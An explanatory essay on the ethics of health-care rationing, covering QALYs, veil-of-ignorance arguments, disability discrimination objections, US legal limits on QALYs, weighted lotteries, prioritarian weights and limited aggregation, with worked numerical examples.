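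The usual reply is that our description of the outcomes is incomplete. Bob goes without a kidney whether he loses a fair toss or an official simply picks Ann, but in the second case he also suffers an injustice. Once we count that injustice as part of the outcome, the toss leads to better outcomes and no longer conflicts with the axiom.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the axioms alone cannot give a complete rule. Bob's health is the same either way, so QALYs cannot be all that matters. The hospital also has to decide how bad the injustice is, which the axioms do not determine. If Ann would gain more from the kidney than Bob, and the injustice is as bad as losing one QALY, the hospital should toss a coin whenever their gains differ by less than two QALYs. If the injustice is as bad as losing three QALYs, it should toss whenever their gains differ by less than six.

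There is also a technical problem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the proof assumes any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob. That is harder to accept once "lost a fair toss" is one of Bob's outcomes, because somebody else must then have won it.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi has a second argument for adding up utilities. He says that a person who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire is not making a moral judgement. To make one, that person would have to choose as if he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in society. A rational person would then maximise expected utility, which with n people is the average utility, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n. If the number of people is fixed, this gives the same ranking as the total.

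The philosopher John Rawls used a very similar device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He reached a very different rule, called maximin, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces the difference to the assumptions. Harsanyi's choosers think that they are equally likely to be anyone, know how good each position would be, and maximise expected utility. Rawls's choosers cannot put a probability on any position and know little more than which one is worst, so they guard against it. (Rawls applied his rule to rights, income and other general resources, and its use for health is an extension by others.)

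*Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In health care, it would require spending an entire budget on a tiny improvement for the worst-off patients if nothing else could help them.

Buchak thinks neither Harsanyi's attitude to risk nor Rawls's is the only rational one. People can reasonably give more weight to the worse possibilities while still caring about the better ones. In one of her examples, one policy leaves 20% of people at a utility of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while another leaves everyone at 4. The first policy has a slightly higher average, 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers it. Rawls's chooser prefers the second, and so does a moderately cautious person, who might value the first at only about 3.1.

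But people differ in how cautious they are, and a society needs one rule. To choose one, Buchak looks at how we take risks for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder. Heat would either help a lot or cause intense pain, depending on the injury, while ice is safer but helps less. If we do not know his attitude to risk, she thinks we should normally use the ice. She concludes that a society should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, which gives the worst off extra weight, but not all the weight. She also says that we may not be able to draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, in which case we cannot derive exact weights this way.

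The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin let his choosers know much more. He asked what health insurance people would buy if wealth were fairly distributed and everyone knew what treatments cost and achieved, but nobody knew their own risk of illness. Dworkin thought hardly anyone would insure for years of life support in a permanent vegetative state, so a fair system need not provide it. Because people would pay for the insurance themselves, they would compare health care with everything else they could buy. His approach could therefore help set the size of a health budget, which the other rules take as given.

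Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, asks a narrower question: how would a prudent saver spread a fixed amount of care over a whole life? He compares two schemes. Under the first, nobody over 70 can have certain expensive life-extending treatments, and the savings pay for developing several of them. Under the second, age does not matter, but the system can afford only one such treatment for everyone who needs it, or several by lottery, so fewer people reach 70. Daniels thinks a prudent person might well choose the first scheme and spend some of the savings on better support in old age. He considers this fair because the rule moves care between the stages of one life rather than from one person to another.

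People go through the stages of life but not through every disease, so we cannot use the prudent saver to choose between a patient with cystic fibrosis and one with heart failure. Daniels also doubts that real consumers would give fair answers, because they know too much about their own prospects. He would keep them from knowing their age, health, family and wealth, and suggests that they would then protect a normal range of opportunities at each stage of life. He says that he is not defending this version of the veil of ignorance.

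### One budget and three answers

These rules can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 people and enough money for one of three programmes, each of which would help a different group.

| Programme | People helped | Lifetime QALYs without it | Gain per person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood disease | 10 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Heart disease | 30 | 40 | 5 | 150 |
| Joint pain | 60 | 70 | 3 | 180 |

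Maximising total QALYs selects the joint-pain programme. A worst-off rule selects the programme for childhood disease, because only that one helps the people with ten QALYs.

For an insurance rule, imagine a person who has an equal chance of being any of the 100 and can insure against one of the three conditions. Suppose she is cautious in a way Buchak describes, and squares the probability of each benefit, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. She is certain of at least ten QALYs. She has a 90% chance of 30 more, which counts as 81%, and a 60% chance of another 30 after that, which counts as 36%.

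An extra QALY for the joint-pain group therefore gets a weight of 0.36. The weight is 0.81 minus 0.36, or 0.45, for the heart-disease group and 1 minus 0.81, or 0.19, for the childhood-disease group. These weights are for whole groups, and the weight per person is highest for the ten people with the childhood disease. Multiplying each group's weight by its gain per person gives 1.08 for joint pain, 2.25 for heart disease and 0.76 for the childhood disease, so she chooses the heart-disease programme.

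Her choice depends on how cautious she is. If she used the probabilities unchanged, she would choose the joint-pain programme, as Harsanyi would. If she raised them to the eighth power instead of squaring them, she would choose the childhood-disease programme. The veil of ignorance makes her impartial, but it does not determine which power she should use.

### What a rule commits one to

Derivations are more useful for testing a rule than for producing one. Suppose that a hospital can give two patients nine healthy years each, or give one of them 20 years and let the other die. Maximising QALYs favours the second option, by 20 to 18. Now suppose the hospital could toss a coin to decide who gets the 20 years. Both patients are cautious and would rather have nine years for certain, so the Pareto principle implies that treating both is better than the toss. If it does not matter which patient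 gets the 20 years, expected utility theory implies that the toss is as good as simply giving them to one patient. Treating both is therefore better than giving one patient 20 years, even though it produces fewer QALYs.

Someone who still wants to maximise QALYs has to reject some part of that argument. They could overrule a choice both patients agree on, say that it does matter who gets the 20 years, reject expected utility theory for moral decisions, or say that the patients are wrong to be cautious about their own lives. Each position has defenders, but someone who favoured maximising QALYs because it sounded neutral may not have known that they needed one of them. Bleichrodt and colleagues similarly say that their own theorem can be used to criticise QALYs just as well as to defend them.

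## Can quality of life count without disadvantaging disabled people?

Suppose Tom and Maya, both 40, need the same life-saving treatment, and there is only enough for one of them. Either would live ten more years with it. Tom is otherwise healthy. Maya was born with a disability that the treatment would not change, and the health service gives her state of health a weight of 0.8. Treating Tom adds 10 QALYs and treating Maya adds 8, so maximising QALYs favours Tom. If the treatment costs £300,000, each QALY costs £30,000 for Tom and £37,500 for Maya. A service with a threshold of £35,000 per QALY would pay for Tom's treatment but not Maya's.

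A body like NICE would rarely face exactly this choice, because it assesses a treatment for everyone with a condition and does not consider each patient's other health problems. But the same arithmetic applies when the disease itself causes the disability, as with a drug that extends the lives of people with muscular dystrophy.

### Double jeopardy

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts that QALYs are useful for choosing between treatments for one patient. If a patient would prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort, the treatment that gives the healthy year is better for that patient. But Harris argues that it does not follow that doctors should give one person a healthy year and let another die who could have had three uncomfortable years. He imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, competing for treatment with a patient who would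 get about five years of perfect health. Both want equally to live. Harris calls choosing between them by QALYs double jeopardy, because the victim would be denied life-saving treatment on account of the disability the accident had already caused.

Philosophy, et cetera's *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) replies that nobody's interests count for less on this approach. The calculation includes only the benefit of treatment, not past misfortune. If the treatment also cured Maya's disability, she would gain 10 QALYs, the same as Tom. If it left Tom with her disability, he would gain 8. Chappell, in *Against “Saving Lives”*, argues more generally that considering two people's interests equally means giving the larger benefit, whoever gets it. *Disability, discrimination and death* adds that a treatment can be worth less to a patient because it would leave her in worse health, but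 that this does not make her worth less as a person.

These replies show that QALYs do not penalise Maya for her past. They don't settle Harris's main point that a ranking that makes sense within one life may not be a fair way to choose between two people. Maya has also had less good health than Tom so far, and she would now lose the rest of her life.

Peter Singer and colleagues tried to answer Harris with a veil of ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be either patient has an even chance of surviving whichever one the doctors save, so she should want them to save the one with the better life. John, Millum and Wasserman (2016), in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, object that she is choosing between whole lives. In their example, both patients are 40 and could live to 80, one always in full health and the other always at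 a weight of 0.55. If the doctors save the healthy patient, she has an even chance of 80 QALYs or 22. If they save the disabled patient, she has an even chance of 44 or 40. The first option is better on average, by 51 to 42, but a cautious person could prefer the second. The chooser who squared her probabilities in the budget example would value the second at 41 and the first at only 36.5, so this argument also depends on how cautious people should be.

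ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announces research that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. That cannot be true in the case of Tom and Maya, because multiplying Maya's ten years by 0.8 puts her at a disadvantage. It could still be true of a whole health budget, because the weights that count against Maya when her life is at stake also favour treatments that would improve her health.

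### Four unwelcome consequences

Even if QALYs discriminate, every alternative may be worse. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, compare the problem to an air bubble that moves elsewhere when you push it down. They imagine two healthy 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, who catch a disease that will soon kill them if untreated. The hospital can treat only one of them and has three options.

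| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 45 years, blind | Dies | Dies |
| Beth | Dies | 60 years, blind | 35 years, full health |
| QALYs, if blindness has a weight of 0.5 | 22.5 | 30 | 35 |

After careful thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Beckstead and Ord then compare the options in pairs and show that any way of choosing must do at least one of four things:

- It prefers X to Y. Both women would be blind, but Beth would live 15 years longer. The version of the argument in *Rationing and rationality* (2013) calls this a preference for early death, and the later one calls it a preference for smaller benefits.
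- It prefers Y to Z. This is a pointless violation of autonomy, because Beth gets the treatment she likes less and Alice dies either way.
- It prefers Z to X. This is disability discrimination, because Alice would live ten years longer than Beth and only her blindness counts against her.
- It prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. These preferences are cyclic, so whichever option the hospital picks, it prefers another.

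A hospital with cyclic preferences would pay a penny to move from X to Y, another to move from Y to Z, and a third to move back to X, leaving it where it started but with less money. Calling X and Z equal does not help, because if Y is better than X and Z is better than Y, then Z must be better than X, unless we give up the consistency that a complete rule requires.

Maximising QALYs puts Z first, then Y, then X, so it does only the third of the four. Beckstead and Ord think people are most likely to accept either disability discrimination or cyclic preferences, and they reject cyclic preferences because a hospital cannot sensibly follow them. They conclude that the QALY approach is more plausible than its competitors, and that it is far from clear we should give up the health it produces.

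### Ways to resist the argument

Someone could accept the cycle and try to make it harmless by giving the right to treatment to the patient who could gain the most years, then letting that patient choose which treatment to have. If only X and Z are available, Alice wins. If Y is also available, Beth wins because she could live for 60 years with it, but she then chooses Z. Beckstead and Ord imagine a doctor about to inject Beth with Z when the vial of Y falls off the table and breaks. Under this rule, he must now treat Alice instead. If he could not remember whether he had any Y, he would have to search the clinic for it, even though nobody was going to use it. Lotteries have a similar problem, because the availability of a treatment that Beth would refuse can change Alice's chances.

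John and colleagues question the other steps. They say it can be right to give a smaller benefit to someone who is worse off. This does not apply to the original case, because Alice and Beth were equally healthy until now and both face death at 20. But if Alice had been blind from birth, she would have had only 10 QALYs to Beth's 20, and preferring X to Y would no longer look perverse. The argument is therefore weaker for people like Maya, who are the main concern of the discrimination objection.

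They also say that Beth has no right to her preferred treatment until we have decided that she should be treated at all. That may be true, but the step does not depend on her having that right. Z is better for Beth than Y and no worse for Alice, so the Pareto principle is enough to support the step.

Davies's more damaging objection, in *Bursting Bubbles?*, is that the QALY approach can produce a cycle too. Chris could live for 60 years blind. Don could live for either 55 years blind or 35 in full health. If a year of blindness counts as 0.5 QALYs, Don's 35 healthy years rank first (35 QALYs), followed by Chris's 60 years (30) and Don's 55 blind years (27.5). But Don prefers his 55 blind years to his 35 healthy ones, so a hospital that respects his choice has cyclic preferences again.

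Beckstead and Ord could reply that overruling Don is not pointless, because it produces more QALYs. Davies answers that patients may then choose only what the experts already think best, so autonomy has no value of its own. Counting years without quality weights avoids the cycle in Don's case but creates one in Beth's. Davies considers looking only at the option each patient would actually choose, but this gives patients a reason to lie. Beth, for example, could gain priority over Alice by pretending to prefer 60 years of blindness.

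Davies seems right that the conflict is between patients' preferences and any fixed measure of benefit. The QALY approach still has one advantage, because Beckstead and Ord say that most people share Beth's preference. But most people have never been blind, and blind people may agree with Don.

### Should patients or the public set the weights?

Health economists usually take quality weights from the general public, as England's new value set does. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) points out that the public rates some states of health as worse than being dead, although patients in those states usually consider their lives well worth living. Such states get a negative weight. At a weight of −0.1, ten more years of life would count as a loss of 1 QALY, and a health service that followed this arithmetic would refuse to extend the patient's life even if the treatment were free.

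Part of the explanation is that people adjust their goals after becoming disabled, and do so better than they expected. John and colleagues think the standard weights for most disabilities are far too low for this reason. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further and argues that a physical disability can make life harder without making it worse overall. John and colleagues find this plausible for deafness but not for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys a person's ability to move and leads to an early death.

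The central claim in the replies to Harris was that Maya would gain less than Tom. If 0.8 reflects only what other people imagine her life is like, and she would rate it at 0.95, that claim is much weaker. Defenders of public weights say that these weights reflect what the public wants, but that does not show that Maya herself would gain less.

Using patients' weights also has a drawback, because it lowers the value assigned to curing a disability. If the weight for Maya's disability rises from 0.8 to 0.95, saving her life for ten years is worth 9.5 QALYs instead of 8, but curing her disability for ten years is worth 0.5 QALYs instead of 2. At £30,000 per QALY, the most a service would pay for the cure falls from £60,000 to £15,000. John and colleagues accept this result if people with the condition really think it makes little difference. It is harder to accept if they rate their lives highly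 because they have given up on things they used to want.

### Repairs and what they give up

The simplest fix is to count every added year as 1, as long as the patient thinks her life is worth living. Erik Nord and others proposed ignoring quality weights in this way when deciding whose life to save. Maya and Tom would then gain 10 each.

Dropping quality weights does not end the disadvantage for people whose disability shortens their lives. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* gives an example with ten treatments, in which each disabled patient would gain 15 years at a quality weight of 0.8 and each non-disabled patient would gain 20 healthy years. Giving nine treatments to non-disabled patients and one to a disabled patient produces 192 QALYs, against 160 for an even split. Without quality weights, the uneven split still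 produces more, with 195 years against 175.

A worse problem, which Peter Ubel and colleagues described as a trap, is that curing a disability is worth nothing if a year with it counts for as much as a year without it. They suggest ignoring quality-of-life weights when saving lives but using them when improving health. John and colleagues object that this gives identical results different values. A single treatment that saved Maya's life and cured her would be worth 10 QALYs, while separate treatments to save her and cure her would be worth 12 in total. A service paying £30,000 per QALY would pay up to £300,000 for the single treatment and £360,000 for the pair. It could value the pair as one package, but it would then have to decide whether they still count as one if the cure comes a month or a year later.

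*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* examines another method, called GRACE, which in effect divides the quality of the added years by the patient's quality of life beforehand. In the simplest case, each of Maya's years counts as 0.8/0.8, or 1, the same as Tom's. But if the treatment also cured her, each year would count as 1/0.8, or 1.25. The service would then prefer to save her over Tom, although either choice gives one person ten healthy years.

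Harris would avoid quality weights by generally saving lives first and improving them with whatever money is left. This could mean paying to extend one person's life by a few days before relieving many people's chronic pain, though he allows rare exceptions for extreme pain.

John and colleagues prefer to keep the weights and give extra priority to the worst off. In their example, two 40-year-old patients would each live another 40 years if saved, Cecile in full health and Roberto with a congenital disease that has a weight of 0.5. Saving Cecile leaves her with 80 lifetime QALYs and Roberto with 20. Saving Roberto leaves them with 40 each. His gain is half as large as hers, so he gets the treatment if each QALY counts more than twice as much for him as for her. If Roberto would live only four more years, he would gain just 2 QALYs, and John and colleagues would save Cecile.

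This repair explains more cases than the others. It can even justify preferring Maya to Tom when the treatment would cure her, because she has had less good health so far. But someone has to choose the extra weight, and disabled people will still sometimes lose out because of their disability. It also gives little extra priority to people who have only just become disabled, such as Harris's accident victim, who may have been healthy until the crash.

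### What US law forbids

The US federal government had already rejected Oregon's rationing plan as discriminatory when Congress restricted QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act bans using QALYs in Medicare "as a threshold to determine coverage, reimbursement, or incentive programs" (quoted in PIPC 2026), but it does not stop researchers from calculating them. PIPC, a coalition that campaigns against QALYs, argues that GLOBE, a proposed Medicare pricing model, would violate the ban.

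A broader rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), took effect in July 2024. Hospitals, state agencies and others that receive money from the department may not deny people care or give them unequal access by using any tool "that discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods*, 2024). While the rule was still a draft, patient groups complained in a letter published by AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, that it covers less than the 2010 Act because it mentions only life extension. A state Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, could apparently comply by counting added years equally and keeping quality weights for treatments that only improve health. That is close to what Ubel and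 colleagues proposed, and it has the same difficulty with treatments that both extend life and improve health.

More recent changes to the disability rules concern other matters. Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review December 19, 2025* (2025) describes a proposal about gender dysphoria, and HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives organisations another year to make their websites and apps accessible.

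The 2010 ban does not cover Medicaid or veterans' care. The House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to extend it to all federal health programmes, as the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reports, but that bill did not become law. Its successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would bar QALYs from coverage and payment decisions across those programmes. The bill went to two committees the day it was introduced in June 2025, its last recorded action according to Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

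## Which conflicts do general principles leave unresolved?

Anyone who thinks that maximising QALYs is unfair to Maya, or to patients who dislike gambles, still has to say what a health service should do instead. Daniels (1996), in *Rationing fairly*, argues that philosophers are not ready to help, because they remain unsure how to solve four general problems. Three of these are about who gets what: when to prefer the best outcome to a fair chance for everybody, how much priority to give the worst off, and when many small benefits outweigh a few large ones. (The fourth is when to leave such choices to a democratic process.)

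### Alice, Betty and one heart

Alice and Betty need the same donor heart. They are the same age, have waited equally long, and will each die within a week without it. With the heart, Alice would live two years and Betty 20. Someone who wants the best outcome would give it to Betty. In his 1998 paper, Daniels imagines Alice replying that two years are worth having, and asking why she should give up her only chance of survival because Betty could live longer. She wants a lottery that gives them equal chances.

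The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a compromise, in which each patient's chance is proportional to the benefit she would get. Daniels describes this as giving Alice one side of a ten-sided die. (Betty would gain ten times as much as Alice, so strict proportion needs 11 sides, one for Alice and ten for Betty.)

| Method | Alice's chance | Betty's chance | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the heart to Betty | 0% | 100% | 20 |
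| Lottery weighted by benefit | 9% | 91% | 18.4 |
| Even lottery | 50% | 50% | 11 |

Compared with simply choosing Betty, the even lottery loses nine years of life on average and the weighted lottery loses less than two. To decide whether either lottery is worth that loss, a hospital needs to know why it matters that Alice gets a chance, given that she will probably die anyway under the weighted lottery.

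The philosopher John Broome holds that QALYs measure only benefit, and that fairness is a separate consideration that may conflict with it. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for Broome, some reasons for treating a patient are duties owed to her, which he calls claims. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Alice and Betty have equal claims to a single heart, the only perfectly fair option is to throw it away, because then neither gets more than the other. Nobody should do that, so Broome accepts that benefit sometimes outweighs fairness. A lottery is second best. Only one patient gets the heart, but the hospital has treated them equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance.

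When claims are unequal, Broome's principle calls for unequal chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, gives the formula, which for two patients is:

Alice's chance = strength of Alice's claim ÷ (strength of Alice's claim + strength of Betty's claim)

If Betty's claim is twice as strong as Alice's, Alice's chance is one in three. If Betty's claim is ten times as strong, Alice's chance is one in 11, as in Brock's lottery.

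But the formula does not determine how strong the claims are. Piller points out that Broome's theory also leaves open what people have a claim to. If patients have a claim to years of life, Betty's is plausibly ten times as strong as Alice's. If they have a claim to the treatment they need to survive, the two claims are equal and Alice should get her even lottery. So the theory can support either lottery, depending on an ethical judgement that it does not supply.

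James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can calculate the right chances for a lottery, because nobody knows how much more an arm should count than a finger. Sharadin replies that a lottery needs only the ratio between two claims, which is sometimes clear, and that a theory of fairness does not have to explain how to measure claims. That is a reasonable defence of Broome, whose theory was never meant to cover everything, but a hospital that wants to derive the chances still needs a way to compare claims when the ratio is unclear.

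It may also be wrong to hold a lottery when claims are very unequal. Brad Hooker imagines a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. If the life matters a thousand times more, a weighted lottery would give the second person roughly one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving them none. Piller agrees, and thinks Broome's theory allows this. If the strengths of two claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, giving the medicine straight to the person with the stronger claim deprives the other of a 49% chance, though their claims are almost equal, so a lottery seems fairer. If the ratio is 90 to 10, refusing a lottery takes away only a 10% chance, while holding one risks satisfying a much weaker claim. Piller favours a lottery only in the first case, but says that this comparison is a further judgement that isn't part of the theory. If Betty's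 claim is ten times as strong, Piller's reasoning suggests that she should get the heart without a lottery, and Brock's compromise looks less attractive in the case for which Daniels discusses it.

In *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, Fumagalli (2021) is more sceptical about lotteries in general, arguing that patients' claims are hardly ever exactly equal and that doctors can often tell whose is stronger even if they cannot say by how much. A weighted lottery requires them to quantify the difference, so it can need more information than a direct choice. Fumagalli also denies that having a chance of treatment is a benefit in addition to the benefit of treatment.

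These are good reasons not to hold a lottery just because a choice is difficult or painful. But Fumagalli deliberately takes no position on what makes one claim stronger than another. Alice could agree that hearts should go to the patient with the strongest claim and still deny that Betty's extra 18 years give Betty a stronger claim.

Daniels criticised Brock's proposal as arbitrary because it gives a precise answer where our moral views are imprecise. He later thought a weighted lottery would be less arbitrary if people had discussed the relevant reasons and agreed how much weight to give them. But their agreement would then justify the weights, and a different group might agree on different ones.

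Health budgets raise the same problem. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments for different groups of patients, and one treatment restores people to better health. The patients who would benefit less can make Alice's complaint. A service can sometimes split its budget to treat some patients in each group, whereas a heart can go to only one patient. The service must then decide how much total health to give up in order to treat some of each group.

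### How much priority should the worst off get?

Alice and Betty were equally badly off to begin with, but often one group of patients is much sicker than another and would gain less from treatment. Daniels considers two treatments, A and B, when a health plan can afford only one and the patients who need A are much worse off. On the maximin view, the plan should choose A, however little it helps. On the maximising view, it should choose whichever treatment does more good in total.

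Daniels put cases like this to groups of students and health professionals, and found that only very small minorities took either position. Most people preferred A when the benefits were nearly equal and B when it would do much more good. They differed a lot in how much benefit they would give up to help the worse-off group. (These were informal polls, so they show that people disagree but not how common each view is.)

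Philosophers often express the middle position, called prioritarianism, as a weighted sum of benefits:

V = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here b₁ is the first person's gain in QALYs, and w₁ is a weight that is larger if that person is worse off. Suppose A and B would each help 100 people, and A gives each person 2 QALYs. We can set the weight for B's patients at 1 and vary the weight for A's patients, first if B gives each person 3 QALYs and then if it gives 5.

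| Weight for A's patients | Value of A | Value of B at 3 QALYs each | Value of B at 5 QALYs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| 3 | 600 | 300 | 500 |

With a weight of 1, the formula maximises QALYs, and B wins in both cases. A wins once the weight exceeds 1.5 if B gives 3 QALYs, or 2.5 if B gives 5, so with a weight of 2, A wins only in the first case. A weight of 2 means the plan would give up as many as two QALYs for the less sick group to gain one for the sicker group.

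No argument seems able to show that the weight should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3. The principle that benefits to the worse off matter more requires only that it be greater than 1. Consistency doesn't help, because a service that always uses 1.2 is as consistent as one that always uses 4. The veil of ignorance doesn't help either. Buchak's version depends on how cautious a person can reasonably be, and Daniels notes that philosophers also dispute whether people behind the veil may gamble at all on which patient they will turn out to be.

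Discussing cases can rule out some severity weights, but not enough to settle on one. Daniels describes one person who cannot turn away from A's patients because they are so badly off, and another who cannot ask B's patients to give up a much larger benefit. Both reasons are real, but neither determines how much weight severity should get, so health services that use severity weights have had to choose them.

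People also disagree about who counts as worst off. John and colleagues gave priority to patients with the fewest lifetime QALYs, while Kerstein and Bognar would also count how much a patient is suffering now. Herlitz, too, rejects prioritizing patients by lifetime QALYs alone in *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*. Until a service settles this, it cannot decide which patients should get the larger weight, let alone how large that weight should be.

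Patients' condition after treatment can matter too. Some of the people Daniels polled gave less priority to the sicker group if treatment would leave them much healthier than the other group. A distinct minority preferred to help the less sick patient if she alone would be able to work and live normally again. Some of them were thinking of her contribution to society, and others of her happiness. A formula could include all these considerations, but each would need its own weight.

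If benefits to the worse off get any finite extra weight, preventing enough headaches will also outweigh saving a life. Suppose that saving a young woman's life adds 40 QALYs, and that a headache lowers someone's quality of life by 0.2 for one day. Preventing 73,000 headaches then produces as many QALYs as saving her life. If her QALYs count ten times as much because she is so badly off, the number rises to 730,000, and a larger weight would raise it further.

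### Do the numbers count at all?

One way to avoid this consequence is to refuse to add up benefits to different people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He would do the same if there were 50 people on the other side.

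Taurek's reason is that a loss is always a loss to somebody. David and each of the five could lose a life, but nobody could lose five. If the drug protected valuable objects instead of people, we would protect five rather than one, because we would end up with more of value. Taurek thinks that treating people this way misses that each death matters because it matters so much to the person who dies.

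Taurek also has an argument about smaller losses, which Parfit (1978) reconstructs in *Innumerate Ethics*. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The first premise is that the second stranger, if the choice were his, could permissibly save his own arm. The second is that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. It follows that we are not obliged to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the second stranger could make the second premise false. An obvious difference is that the arm is his. We usually allow people to give their own interests some extra weight, but a doctor choosing between two patients has no such interest at stake.

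The coin toss is harder to dismiss. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees with Taurek that it is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. But he thinks we should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A toss would save three people on average, two fewer than if we saved the five. That explains why most people would save the five, but Taurek would not be persuaded, because he denies that the total matters. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks we need not choose between always saving the larger group and always tossing a coin, since numbers can matter without settling every case.

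The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to show, without adding anything up, that we should save the larger group. Suppose the drug could save either David or Emma, whose claims are equally strong, and that giving it to Emma would also save Frank. If we toss a coin, we do exactly what we would have done without Frank, so he can object that we have given his life no weight. Emma's claim balances David's, so Frank's should break the tie. Frank makes this objection on his own behalf, without appealing to the total number of lives.

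Taurek could answer that Frank's life does have weight, because Frank gets the same 50% chance as David and Emma. To reject this answer, Scanlon has to say that an extra person must affect which group we save, which Taurek denies. It is also doubtful that Scanlon's argument avoids adding claims together, because Frank's claim is decisive only because Emma's is already on the same side. David might reasonably say that he has lost to the two of them together.

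Even if Scanlon's tie-breaking argument works, it covers few of the choices a health service makes. It does not apply to a choice between saving one person from death and saving five others from paralysis, because death and paralysis are not equal harms. And if every extra claim can break a tie, trivial ones can too. Frances Kamm thinks a sore throat should make no difference when the choice is between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a third person's sore throat. So Scanlon's argument needs to be limited to claims that are serious enough.

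### Counting only serious claims

Kamm and Scanlon both accept such a limit. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, we should ignore irrelevant claims and choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant ones, giving stronger claims more weight.

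On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can be more important than saving one young adult's life, but no number of day-long headaches can outweigh that life. Utilitarians and prioritarians must accept that enough cases of paraplegia or enough headaches could outweigh it. Supporters of maximin must save the life in both cases.

Many people seem to share Voorhoeve's judgements. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but headaches could not. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% thought that enough cases of either could outweigh a life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative, even of philosophers. The answers themselves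 also call for caution. Daniels cites David Eddy's point that our intuitions about treatments rest largely on comparing one patient with one other, and are much less developed when one patient competes with many.

Voorhoeve separates relevant from irrelevant claims using the permission to favor oneself, which Taurek's argument about the arm also uses. In Voorhoeve's test, the person facing the smaller harm owns the only cure, which could instead save a stranger's life. This person cares about himself as much, and about the stranger as little, as morality allows. His claim is relevant if he may keep the cure. Voorhoeve thinks that a man may save himself from paraplegia rather than save the stranger, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Kamm similarly suggests that we may be able to weigh the combined loss of many arms against a life, because nobody has to sacrifice an arm to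 save someone else.

John Halstead objects that there are endless ways to modify a theory until it gives the answers we want, and that these modifications need a justification of their own. Voorhoeve replies that he is using reflective equilibrium, so the fit with our judgements is itself part of the justification. He also says the test rests on respect for the person with the most at stake, because it excludes claims that people could not decently press against hers, even on their own behalf.

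That shows the theory is more than a list of verdicts. But the test gives clear answers mainly in cases where we already had them. Most people would excuse a man who kept his arm and condemn one who avoided a headache, but they may disagree about a thumb or the hearing in one ear. To settle these cases, Voorhoeve would need to know exactly how much we owe to strangers, which is at least as controversial as rationing.

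### Lives, legs and fingers

Suppose we could agree on the line. There would still be a problem when more than two kinds of harm are involved. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, supposes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one life, and that saving ten people from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Let losing a leg be the severe impairment and losing a finger the mild one. A hospital can do only one of three things:

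- save one person's life
- save ten people from losing a leg
- save 100 people from losing a finger

Saving the ten legs outweighs saving the life, and saving the 100 fingers outweighs saving the ten legs. But the life takes priority over the fingers, because losing a finger is not relevant when a life is at stake, so the hospital's preferences are cyclic.

If it compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, any of the three can win, depending on which pair it compares first. If it starts with the life and the legs, the legs win and then lose to the fingers. If it starts with the fingers and the life, the life wins and then loses to the legs. If it starts with the legs and the fingers, the fingers win and then lose to the life.

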